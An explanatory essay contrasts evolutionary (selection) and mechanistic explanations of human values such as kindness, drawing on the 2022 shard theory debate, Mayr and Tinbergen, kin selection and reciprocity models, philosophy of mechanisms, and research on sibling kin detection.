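# Explaining human values by evolution and by mechanism: what an account of value formation must include

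## What are the two ways to explain a value?

Value formation is the process by which a person comes to care about things, such as other people, honesty or the place they grew up in. Researchers explain it in two ways. A selection explanation accounts for a trait's spread through a population by its effects on reproduction. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and steps that produce the trait in an individual, from inherited brain circuits to childhood experiences. Biologists have long distinguished the two. In 2022, a debate among researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, gave the distinction new relevance.

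Kindness is a good test case. It means caring about another's welfare for its own sake and acting on that care. Some writers call much the same thing "niceness" or "prosociality".

Suppose a four-year-old girl hears her younger brother fall and start to cry, and she goes over to hug him. A selection explanation of the hug might be that siblings share many of their genes, so children who looked after a brother or sister helped copies of their own genes survive, and over many generations the dispositions behind such care became common. This selection happened before the girl was born, and the explanation applies equally to the boy next door, who has the same evolutionary history but walks away when his sister cries.

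A mechanistic explanation starts with events in the girl's own life. She may find the noise upsetting, and she has learned enough about people to know that it means her brother is in pain. When she hugged him before, he calmed down or smiled, or her mother smiled at her, and each time something in her brain strengthened whatever had led to that result. This is only a sketch, and any step in it could be wrong.

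Accounts like this one borrow a few terms from the study of learning. Reward is a signal in the brain that strengthens the behaviour or thoughts that came before it. An innate reward, such as a sweet taste, comes from inherited circuitry and needs no learning. A learned reinforcer, such as money, acts as a reward only because it has accompanied other rewards. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. The girl did a dozen things in the minute before her brother calmed down, including stepping on the rug, and only some of them helped. In predictive learning, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning, the brain predicts its own next experience and corrects its errors, without needing a reward. Predictive learning builds a world model, the learned set of concepts and expectations the brain uses to represent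 its surroundings, other people and itself.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, uses several of these terms in one example. A person sees a friend smile, and the smile triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence on later choices that becomes active in similar situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed the theory, call such influences "shards" and hold that human values consist of them.

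### Two sentences from 2022

In the same year, Turner and Pope published a post urging alignment researchers to study how humans form their values. Some readers doubted that this would help. One wrote that people had already thought about why humans care for each other, and had concluded that many of the mechanisms would not carry over to an AI. Another exchange was about what a mechanism is. A sceptic said they had never seen a truly mechanistic, step-by-step explanation of anything in human psychology, and asked for an example.

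The reply contrasted two sentences. One was that humans are nice because selection made them nice, and the commenter marked it as non-mechanistic. The other was a template for a mechanistic answer. Put more plainly, it runs like this: people are nice because they have habits of thought that particular situations set off; certain reward circuits built up those habits through reinforcement; this happens to most people during childhood, because most children have certain experiences; and the rewards strengthened the right thoughts because predictive learning had by then supplied most of the concepts the child needed. Letters of the alphabet stand in for the details, and they leave three sets of blanks:

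- the reward circuits that do the reinforcing (A, B, C)
- the childhood experiences that bring most people to the same result (D, E, F)
- the timelines from developmental psychology that would confirm that the concepts come first (G, H, I)

The commenter added a further possibility, "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that the world's structure leads different learners to much the same concepts. Children with different upbringings would then form similar ideas of another person's pain. The commenter also admitted to having only parts of the explanation.

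The comparison between the two explanations is uneven. The selection explanation in the discussion is a single sentence, about as bare as such an explanation can be, whereas a serious one would have its own blanks and theories to fill them, such as theories about kinship or repeated dealings between the same individuals. The mechanistic template also assumes that reward builds kindness and that concepts come before the reward that uses them, so not every mechanistic theory fits it. For example, someone might hold that the sight of distress moves a child to help without any earlier reward for helping, which would be an equally mechanistic claim.

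The example of the girl and her brother shows why the contrast still holds despite these complaints. She might hug him because his crying is unpleasant and a hug stops it, because she wants her mother's praise, or because she wants him to feel better. All three motives could have had much the same effect on how many children survived in the conditions in which humans evolved, so a selection explanation that mentions only that effect fits them equally well. But only the third motive is kindness, and we can tell the motives apart only by knowing what goes on in the child.

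Much the same argument took place in the comments on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post about why people adopt children, try to prevent wars and pay for malaria nets for strangers when none of this spreads their own genes. Several readers answered with theories of how cooperation evolved. One commenter objected that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by producing learning processes that differ slightly from person to person and build each person's values from their experiences. Another used an idea from statistics, saying that the genome "screens off" evolution. Selection affected the girl's brain only through the genes she inherited, so someone who knew exactly what those genes do and also knew her surroundings would learn nothing more about her brain from the history of her species.

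This seems right as a point about causes, but it is weaker as advice to researchers, because nobody knows exactly what the genes do. A biologist who has reason to think that selection favoured care for close kin can use that as a hint about which circuits to look for, without mistaking it for a description of the circuits.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, gave the distinction its best-known form in 1961. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four causes that he thought equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it had not, and stayed. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate.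 A cold air mass with northerly winds came over that day. Mayr called the day length and the cold air, together with the bird's bodily response to them, proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution ultimate causes, which had their effect over thousands of generations.

Mayr also gave an example of people confusing the two kinds of explanation. Older writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb retorted that even the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land, will grow legs if it is fed thyroid gland. Loeb took this as a correction, but Mayr thought the two sides had answered different questions, and that thyroid hormone and life on land can both be part of a full explanation of a frog's legs.

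Laland, Sterelny, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, report that biologists still widely accept Mayr's account, with good and bad effects, and they list cooperation among the current debates where it matters. Kindness illustrates the good effect, since evidence that selection favoured care for kin does not count against the claim that children learn to be kind, or vice versa.

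Mayr also thought inheritance and learning were compatible. Other birds raise the young cowbird, but once it is independent it seeks out cowbirds, even though it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling treats the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. The cowbird inherits something close to a picture of its own kind, while the gosling inherits a readiness to acquire one. Selection produced both arrangements, so saying that selection produced human kindness leaves open whether people are more like the cowbird or the gosling, which is most of what a mechanistic explanation has to settle.

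Mayr's proximate causes of migration are things acting on the bird that week. A value usually has a longer history, which may go back to infancy, and for that a scheme by the ethologist Niko Tinbergen is more useful. In 1963 Tinbergen took over three problems of biology from Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added a fourth, ontogeny, meaning the development of the individual. Applied to the hug, his four questions come out like this:

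| Tinbergen's question | Applied to the girl | Answer in the 2022 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Survival value | How did comforting a sibling affect survival and reproduction? | The selection sentence implies a benefit but does not name it |
| Evolution | From what older behaviour did it descend, and by what steps? | The selection sentence implies a history but gives no steps |
| Causation | What in her brain and surroundings set off the hug today? | The template has habits of thought that a situation sets off |
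| Ontogeny | How did she become a child who does this? | The template has past reward, childhood experiences and the early learning of concepts |

Most of the blanks in the template concern ontogeny. It is a theory of how kindness develops, and it explains rather little about what happens at the moment of the hug.

The four questions overlap, and Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, notes that Tinbergen himself called the classification "pragmatic rather than logical". Survival value helps drive evolution, so the questions about survival value and evolution are hardly separate. Development has its own mechanisms, affects survival, and also evolves. Taborsky prefers a grid that divides ultimate from proximate explanations and phenotype (the organism's actual traits) from genotype (its inherited genes). The grid has no box for development, which Taborsky treats as a further dimension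 across the whole grid. It does have a box for the interaction of genes and environment, where the learning of values would largely fall.

The grid also clarifies Mayr's example. Mayr counted the warbler's genetic constitution as an ultimate cause, but the same genes are at work in the living bird, so they are a proximate cause too. Likewise, we can ask the ultimate question of why humans have inherited reward circuits and the proximate question of how those circuits affect a four-year-old. Taborsky also warns against treating the boxes as separate parts of nature, because the levels affect one another. How animals develop and behave affects which of them survive, and so which genes the next generation inherits.

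### Purposes, functions and reasons

Natural selection has no purposes, although, as Mayr points out, individuals can act purposefully. People sometimes call selection explanations teleological, meaning that they explain a thing by its purpose or end. This would be a serious objection if it meant that selection wanted humans to be kind. On Mayr's account, a well-adapted animal does not owe its fitness to any purpose of its ancestors or of an outside designer.

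A trait's selected function is an effect the trait had in past generations that explains why it is still common. Saying that comforting is "for" the survival of kin is shorthand for saying that comforting is common now because it helped kin survive in the past. Every cause in this explanation comes before its effect.

The girl's own reason differs from both of these explanations. Her brother is crying and she wants him to stop hurting. She has never heard of genes, and knowing about them makes surprisingly little difference to what adults want. A commenter under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* gave the example of sperm donation, which would allow many men to have far more children than the one or two that most will have, at very little cost. The commenter estimated the reproductive gain at more than 10,000 per cent, yet hardly anyone donates. The figure is rough,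 but men whose goal was to spread their genes would not behave this way. Many people do want children, and some go through IVF to have them, but they want a child and need not think about the function for which that desire was selected.

A person's reason for acting also leaves the mechanism unexplained. "Because he was crying" is a good answer to why she went over, but it assumes that his crying matters to her, which a mechanistic explanation has to account for. Mayr saw no conflict between goal-directed behaviour and ordinary physical causes. He used the word "teleonomic" only for systems that act toward an end because they run on a program, by which he chiefly meant the genetic code, and he allowed that such programs leave room for learning.

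### What counts as a value

In the sense that best fits this question, a value is a lasting influence on a person's choices in favour of some state of the world for its own sake. Someone who wants money only to pay the rent does not value money in this sense.

Philosophers often set further conditions for valuing something. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out Harry Frankfurt's influential account of what makes a desire a person's own. The person must have a higher-order desire to have that desire and to have it lead to action, and must be satisfied with this higher-order desire, with no aversion to it at some further level. On this view, valuing something requires a desire that meets these conditions, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving away does not value smoking. The account suits reflective adults, but a four-year-old may have no opinion about which of her desires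 should move her. It would be odd to conclude that she cannot care about her brother, so the definition above does not require people to endorse their desires.

Shard theory defines a value more broadly, as any influence on decisions that past reward has built up and that particular situations activate. In a discussion of the theory, one defender gave the example of a person who tests positive for COVID and then goes through a lonely spell of isolation. Credit assignment attributes some of the bad experience to the decision to test, and the person becomes slightly less inclined to test again. By the theory's definition, this reluctance is a small value. The defender conceded that using the word so broadly has a real drawback, and preferred to call the reluctance an "anti-COVID-test subshard".

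Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, objected to this use of "values". He thought "desires" or "preferences" would fit better, and that the reluctance to test is an aversion. Others in the discussion noted that "human values" can also mean what all humans care about, the ethical consensus of some group, or the rules a person would endorse out loud. Shard theory uses the phrase for whatever in one person's head does the valuing, whether or not the person would endorse it.

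The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what evidence can show. Suppose past rewards have left the girl with a strong pull toward hugging people who cry. In shard theory, that pull is already a value. Whether it is kindness depends on what she does when hugs do not work. If her brother breaks his arm and screams when she hugs him, she will hug him again or give up if she has only the habit, but she has a reason to let go and fetch their mother if she cares how he feels.

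## What does natural selection explain about kindness?

The 2022 claim that humans are nice because selection made them nice does not explain how selection could favor helping others. Helpers give up time, food or safety, so a gene that disposes people to help should, on the face of it, become rarer. Biologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on whom we should expect people to help.

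### Relatives

An inherited feature can spread in two main ways, as Tooby and Cosmides (1995), in *Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, explain. It can lead its bearer to have more offspring, or it can lead the bearer's relatives to have more, since relatives are likelier than other people to carry the same feature. William Hamilton worked out the theory of this second route, kin selection, in 1964. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a gene for helping when

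*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings it is 1/2. If the girl in the example carries a rare gene, she got it from one of her parents, who had an even chance of passing the same copy to her brother. Any two people share nearly all their DNA, but this does not count toward *r* because a gene that everyone already has cannot spread further.

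Suppose nursing a sick child through a winter lowers the helper's expected number of children by 0.1 and raises the sick child's by 0.3.

| Sick child | *r* | *r* × *b* | Does selection favour helping at a cost of 0.1? | Benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.075 | No | 0.4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.0375 | No | 0.8 |
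| Unrelated child | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is large enough |

Kin selection therefore predicts that people will help close relatives most, and will help more when the need is great and helping takes little from them. It doesn't directly explain why people help strangers. A commenter under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* suggested that early humans were closely related to most of the people they met, so being nice to everyone would have worked well enough. This explanation is limited, because if everyone in a band is kin and their children compete for the same food and mates, helping one relative partly harms another.

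### People who return favours

Reciprocity does not depend on kinship. Robert Trivers analysed it in the early 1970s as "reciprocal altruism", in which a helper makes a sacrifice now and gains later when the other person returns the favour. A simple version is "tit for tat", the strategy of helping a new partner the first time and then doing whatever the partner did last.

Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, and that after each exchange the two people meet again with probability *w*. If both play tit for tat, each gains 2 per exchange, for an average total of 2/(1 − *w*). A cheat who never helps gets 3 from the first exchange with a tit-for-tat player and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore does better if *w* is above 1/3. More generally, it does better if *wb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the receiver and *c* is the cost to the giver. This is Hamilton's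 rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

This account predicts that people will help those they expect to deal with again and stop helping those who cheat them. It does not easily explain an anonymous gift to someone in another country.

One commenter in the same discussion asked how reciprocity gets started. Another answered that a few people whose brains happened to make them play tit for tat would be enough. Whether they would be enough depends on where they live. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. But if *w* is 0.9, two reciprocators who meet gain 20 each, while a cheat gains only 3 from each reciprocator it meets. If both kinds meet the same mix of partners, reciprocators do better than cheats when more than one partner in 18 is a reciprocator. A handful of reciprocators could therefore spread if they lived in one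 camp, but would probably die out if they were scattered across a large population.

### Neighbours and fellow members of a group

The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a more general argument on this kind of clustering in *The Evolution of the Social Contract* and *The Stag Hunt*. As a commenter summarised it, genes spread geographically, so an individual's neighbours tend to share its strategy. Cooperators then mostly meet other cooperators, even if nobody can recognise kin or remember past favours.

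If the cost and benefit stay the same, but cooperators help everyone and defectors help no one, the outcome depends on who meets whom. When people mix at random and half of them cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per meeting and a defector averages 1.5, so cooperation declines. If instead 70 per cent of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, compared with 30 per cent of a defector's, the cooperator averages 1.1 and the defector 0.9, so cooperation spreads. Kinship is one way that cooperators come to meet each other more often, so kin selection is a special case of this argument.

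Cooperation can also spread through imitation, which the commenter considers critical to Skyrms's story. Humans copy success, so people on the border between a cooperative cluster and a less cooperative one will notice that the cooperators do better and copy them. On this view, people help whoever lives around them, related or not, and some communities are much more helpful than others.

The commenter thought the distinction between genes and learning within a lifetime mattered less because the same dynamics held for both. That may be true of how helpful behaviour spreads. But someone who copies a generous neighbour in order to prosper has learned a strategy, and we need a further explanation of how they would come to care about the people they help.

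Group selection is the most disputed of these ideas. Groups with many helpers may outgrow groups with few, even if helpers do worse than non-helpers within each group. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, reject the older belief that selection works for the good of the species, but modern models of selection at several levels do not depend on that belief. Cultural selection works on customs instead of genes. Groups with a custom of sharing may last longer, or other groups may copy the custom. Both group selection and cultural selection predict more kindness to members of one's own group than to outsiders.

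### What the genome screens off

None of these theories describes a brain. If the genome screens off evolution, as a commenter in the 2022 debate held, anyone who wants to know how a brain produces kindness can ignore them. In symbols, the claim is

P(brain | genome, environment, history) = P(brain | genome, environment)

This holds as a claim about causes. Suppose a laboratory assembled the girl's genome from chemicals by chance, with no knowledge of any human being, and a child with this genome developed in the same womb and grew up in the same house and family. She would have the same chance of becoming a child who hugs her brother. The lack of any history of selection behind her genes would not change her development.

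For the equation to be true, "environment" has to include the contents of the egg cell, the mother's behaviour and the customs of the village. Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory by an evolutionary psychologist, recalls Cosmides and Tooby's decades-old argument that the genome need not specify anything that the surroundings reliably supply. For example, objects fall and collide in the same way for every child, so children can learn much of their intuitive physics from experience. If kindness develops like this, the reliable features of childhood are part of its mechanism. Nobody has a full list of those features, but evolutionary history suggests where to look, because selection could use only features that recurred for many generations.

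Until researchers know what the genome does, evolutionary history can also serve as evidence about it. Suppose there are only two candidates for the circuit behind the hug, both invented for this example. A "quiet" circuit gives reward when crying stops, including when the child walks out of earshot. A "relief" circuit gives reward only when the other person shows signs of feeling better. We have no reason to prefer either, so we give each a starting probability of 50 per cent.

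Then an anthropologist finds evidence that for thousands of generations older children looked after younger ones, and that those who stayed with a distressed sibling had more surviving kin. Say that this evidence had a 60 per cent chance of turning up if humans have the relief circuit and a 20 per cent chance if they have the quiet one, because quiet circuits would have let many children wander off. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the relief circuit is now

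(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A direct experiment could easily outweigh this evidence. If a recording of the children's brains gave a result 40 times likelier under the quiet circuit than under the relief circuit, the probability of the relief circuit would drop to about 7 per cent. Without the anthropologist's evidence it would drop to about 2 per cent, so history would still make a small difference. History would no longer affect the probability once we knew for certain which circuit children have.

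The anthropologist's evidence changes our estimate only because the 60 and the 20 differ. If small children in that period could never get out of earshot of a crying sibling, both circuits would have led them to give the same care. The two figures would then be equal, and our estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

### Working back from the problem to the design

Evolutionary psychologists rely much more on evolutionary history than this. Cosmides and Tooby describe the mind as a set of information-processing machines that selection designed to solve adaptive problems. They define an adaptive problem as one that recurred during a species' history and whose solution affected reproduction. They start with the problem, ask what a machine would need to solve it under ancestral conditions, and then test whether people have such a machine. They cite vision research, where scientists have made progress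 by treating depth, motion and shape from shading as separate problems with separate solutions.

Reasoning from natural selection suggests specific abilities that kindness might require. A brain that helped in line with Hamilton's rule would need cues to how closely related the other person is, how much the help would benefit them, and how much the helper would lose by giving it. A brain adapted to reciprocity would need to remember who had done what and to notice cheats. Someone who assumed that children learn kindness through reward might never think to test for these abilities.

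This is the core of Miller's complaint about shard theory. He calls it a "functional" blank slate, meaning that it makes no positive use of what human motives evolved to do. Researchers in his field begin by asking which selection pressures shaped a behaviour, what problem it solves and how the details of its design solve that problem. Miller also observes that many animal species reliably evolve to deal with predators, mates, offspring and kin, and infers that the details of how genes build brains cannot constrain psychological evolution much.

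A defender of shard theory replied by asking whether animals would look any different if genes could not specify a fear of death directly and had to produce it indirectly, through learning. If they would look the same, the two figures in the example are equal, and the animals' success shows only that evolution found some solution, not which one. Cosmides and Tooby accept the general point. They write that an adaptive problem does not uniquely specify the mechanism that solves it, so only empirical studies can decide between the possibilities.

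Functional analysis is thus most useful before the experiments, as a source of hypotheses. Afterwards, it can also help determine whether kindness to strangers is an adaptation or a by-product. Cosmides and Tooby distinguish adaptations, which selection favoured for their effects, from by-products, which come along with adaptations, as the whiteness of bone does. To count as an adaptation, a trait should have many features that suit it to a particular problem, should be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and should not be better explained as a by-product of something else. If people turned out to respond to strangers in need through exactly the cues and feelings that suit the care of kin and partners, with nothing specially suited to strangers, then kindness to strangers would probably be a by-product, and there would be no point in looking for a separate circuit behind it.

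A researcher can use Hamilton's rule to choose experiments and still expect the answer to involve a good deal of general learning. Using the rule does not require accepting the contentious views that evolutionary psychologists hold, such as Tooby and Cosmides's picture of the mind as hundreds or thousands of specialised computers. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) note that people often present and criticise evolutionary psychology as a distinctive and contentious paradigm.

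### Is the division itself sound?

Both camps rely on Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, but biologists disagree about whether people observe it too little or too much. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, think that researchers on human behaviour, including those who study cooperation, often confuse the two. One of their examples, highlighted in a summary by Cognition and Culture, is "strong reciprocity", a disposition to cooperate and to punish cheats that people act on to their own disadvantage, even when they will get nothing in return. The economist Ernst Fehr and others have used it to explain human cooperation. The disposition, if people have it, explains how they come to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why selection failed to eliminate a trait that puts people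 at a disadvantage.

Kevin Laland, Odling-Smee and their colleagues have the opposite worry. In *More on how and why* (2013), they agree that Mayr's distinction still has value, but argue that it led many biologists to believe that an individual's development is irrelevant to evolution. They hold that organisms change the environments that then select among them, so causes run in both directions. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, on the website Niche Construction, adds that some of these changes come from learning and are not under genetic control. For instance, if parents in a community begin to praise children who share, children who respond readily to praise may do better there, and genes for that responsiveness may spread over many generations. Development would then be part of the explanation by selection. The screening-off equation still holds, because the praise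 is part of each child's environment, but a biologist who ignored development would get the history wrong.

Some of the confusion comes from the terms "proximate" and "ultimate." Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, points out that they cover two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends giving up "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous. The girl's upbringing shows why this is sensible. The hugs and smiles of the past three years are historical causes of today's hug, but they are part of its mechanism, not its adaptive function.

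### Carrying out adaptations

Any of these theories could be true without people helping others in order to spread their genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call it a "seductive error" to infer such a motive. Selection is a feedback process that looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, so people mistake its supposed goal for the organism's own. Tooby and Cosmides argue that organisms instead carry out adaptations, mechanisms whose design reflects past conditions. These mechanisms promote reproduction today only to the extent that today's conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

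Taste is the usual example. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste buds served to maximise reproductive success, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They don't, because the liking for rich food evolved when calories were scarce.

Miller's later essay *Biomimetic alignment* argues that animals did not evolve to pursue reproductive success itself because the signs of future success are too unreliable and too slow to learn from. Mutations and uncertainty would easily upset an animal's calculation of its success, other animals could manipulate the calculation, and the animal itself could cheat on it. The delay alone is a serious obstacle. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, and a four-year-old who comforts her brother will wait decades to find out how many nieces and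 nephews she has. But she can see from his face within a minute whether she has comforted him, and a brain that learns from faces can use that feedback.

Contraception is often cited as the point when human desires stopped leading reliably to reproductive success. For most of history the desire for sex led to children whether or not a couple wanted them, and now it need not. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this account, arguing that selection never gave people a drive for genetic success that contraception could break. People are instead disposed to weigh several factors when they consider how many children to have, so foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. On either account, couples who use contraception are acting on desires they already had, none of which is for as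 many descendants as possible.

Some people reply that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard, but this success doesn't show that anyone was trying to multiply genes. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* reports an estimate that humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. We would expect a huge population from animals that want food, safety, sex and company and have become very good at getting them.

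A couple who adopt an unrelated baby take on years of expense for a child with an *r* of about zero. Under Hamilton's rule this is a loss, and the child is unlikely to help them have more descendants. Their choice is less surprising if adults have inherited a readiness to respond to a baby's face, cries and helplessness. Among our ancestors, the baby a person held was probably a relative most of the time, so this response could spread even if it didn't depend on whose baby it was. The adoptive parents are not making a mistake about their genes, because they never cared about their genes in the first place.

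## What must a mechanistic explanation contain?

Adoptive parents may have inherited a readiness to respond to babies, but "readiness" could describe almost any brain mechanism that makes adults pick up a crying child. Philosophers of science have tried to specify when a description of a mechanism explains something. They worked mostly from examples in cell biology, but their standards also help show what an account of kindness needs.

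### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end state. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The signal also depends on how these parts are organised. The molecules would not arrive if the cells were far apart, and they bind only because their shape and charge suit the receptor.

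Each stage must also produce the next. In a diagram that reads A → B → C, the arrows stand for most of the explanation, and an account that doesn't include how A brings about B has a gap. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. The 2022 template for kindness is a sketch in this sense, though it makes its gaps fairly clear by marking them with letters.

Other gaps are harder to see. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* warns about "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can name an activity without describing it. "Reward strengthens the right thoughts" has the same problem. The sentence only restates what we want to explain until someone says how the brain picks out the right thoughts.

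Craver accepts that explanations can leave out lower-level detail, provided the parts they name exist, so an explanation of kindness need not describe molecules. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) goes further and argues that some models of how people recognise and categorise objects are good explanations without being mechanistic. Machamer and colleagues left open whether their analysis extends to psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have generally avoided strict definitions. An account of kindness that fell short of the standards for mechanistic explanation could therefore still be worth having, but we would know less about the effects of changing something in the child or her surroundings.

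### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

A proposed mechanism can have all its parts and still be wrong. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow suggested that cells put the amino acids of a protein in order by fitting them into differently shaped holes in the DNA helix. James Watson proposed that the holes were instead in RNA, a related molecule, because proteins do not form directly on DNA. The sequence of chemical bases in the RNA would determine the shapes of the holes, and so the order of the amino acids.

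The proposed mechanism had parts and activities, and it would have produced the right result. But biologists then compared species and found that DNA varied a great deal, while the RNA in ribosomes, which is most of a cell's RNA, hardly varied. RNA that similar was unlikely to have the different holes that different proteins would need. The actual mechanism involves two other kinds of RNA, one that carries a copy of the DNA sequence and one that delivers the amino acids.

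Craver calls an account like Gamow's a how-possibly model, and an account of the real parts and activities a how-actually model. Plausible accounts lie in between. A model can produce the right result without explaining how the real system produces it. A slide rule can multiply, for example, but most people do not multiply the way it does. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre very well. They insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse, because nobody knew what made the cell membrane let charged particles through. Similarly, we could have a curve that accurately described how often children help at each age and still not know what makes them help.

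One way to test whether a proposed mechanism is the real one is to intervene on its parts. If a part contributes to an outcome, changing the part should change the outcome in the way the account predicts. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops nerve impulses by blocking the channels that let sodium into the cell. Intervening can also show that a predictor is not a cause. Roosters crow before dawn, but making one crow earlier does not make the sun rise earlier. Similarly, if children who share a lot had brains that responded strongly to smiles, this alone would not show that the response makes them share.

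Craver also asks for several independent ways of detecting each part, and for evidence about unusual conditions. Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in ordinary life but different behaviour when something blocks or alters them. The invented "quiet" and "relief" circuits, for example, lead to different behaviour only if the child can walk out of earshot.

### Six requirements for a value

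These standards lead to six requirements for explaining a value built by reward. The table applies each requirement to an account of kindness that starts with smiles as a reward, and gives an observation that would count against the account.

| Requirement | What the account must specify | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate rewards | Which events trigger reward before any learning, and through which circuit | Infants find smiles rewarding only after smiles have come with food or warmth |
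| A source of concepts | How and when the child forms an idea of another person's pain | Children reliably act on other people's pain before they have any such idea |
| A link between rewards and concepts | How an inherited circuit comes to respond to an idea that the child has learned | The circuit responds to the sound of crying but never to the news that someone is hurt |
| A learning rule | Which earlier thoughts a reward strengthens, and how this leads to caring about the other person for their own sake | Helping stops as soon as the smiles stop |
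| Experiences and their timing | What has to happen to the child, and at what ages | Children who missed these experiences grow up just as kind |
| Differences and failures | Why some children care more than others, and what happens when a part doesn't work | People born without a working version of the circuit are no less kind |

The link is easy to overlook because a description of each side can sound complete. For example, someone could describe both a circuit that responds to smiles and the way children learn that other people feel pain, without explaining how the circuit could affect what a child does about pain she has only heard about.

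A single negative result does not always refute a mechanistic explanation. If both smiles and soothing voices reward a child, removing the smiles may make little difference because the voices still reward the child. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance which parts can substitute for each other, or they could explain away any result.

A theory in which distress moves children to help without any reward does not need an innate reward or a learning rule, but it must still explain how distress leads them to help and why it moves some children more than others.

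### Aversion to sex with siblings

The aversion most people feel to sex with a brother or sister is one of the few human values with an account detailed enough to test against these requirements. It counts as a value here, although a negative one, because it lasts and concerns the act itself.

The selection explanation is that inbreeding harms offspring. Some harmful genes are recessive, so they do damage only in a person with two copies. Suppose a man carries one copy of such a gene. The chance that two of his children both inherit it is 1/4, and a child of those two would then have a 1/4 chance of receiving two copies, so the overall risk is 1/16. If one of his children instead had a child with an unrelated person, and 1 in 100 people carried the gene, the risk would be 1/800. Selection therefore favoured people who avoided close relatives as partners. It also favoured helping siblings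 more than other people, for a separate reason described by Hamilton's rule.

Neither reason explains how anyone can tell who their siblings are. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that people develop a sexual aversion to those they live with closely from early childhood. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, turned this into a more detailed model with two cues:

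- seeing one's own mother care for the other person as a newborn
- the number of years the two people lived together before adulthood

In the model, the brain combines these cues into a "kinship index", an internal estimate of how closely related the other person is. A high index increases both aversion to sex with that person and willingness to help them. Lieberman and colleagues argue that people must inherit the use of these cues, because a child would already have to know who her relatives were to learn from experience which cues go with relatedness.

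The model predicts that time spent together should matter much more when a child has not seen the mother nursing the other child as a newborn. An older child can see this, and it is such good evidence of kinship that years together should add little. A younger child never saw the older one as a newborn and has to rely on the years.

Lieberman and colleagues tested this with questionnaires from more than 600 people, because assigning children to different families would be unethical. To measure helping, they asked 154 people aged 16 to 21 how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex between a brother and sister they did not know. *Does morality have a biological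 basis?*, an earlier paper by Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), explains that the question is about other people because participants may be reluctant to disclose their own inclinations.

The table gives the correlation between years lived together and each outcome. Zero means no relation, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

| Outcome | Newborn cue missing | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
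| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, by rank | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

The pattern matches the model's prediction, though the evidence for moral opposition is weak because it comes from so few people. Average helping was also higher when the cue was present. Among people without the cue, helping and aversion rose gradually with years spent together, reaching about the other group's level after 14 to 18 years.

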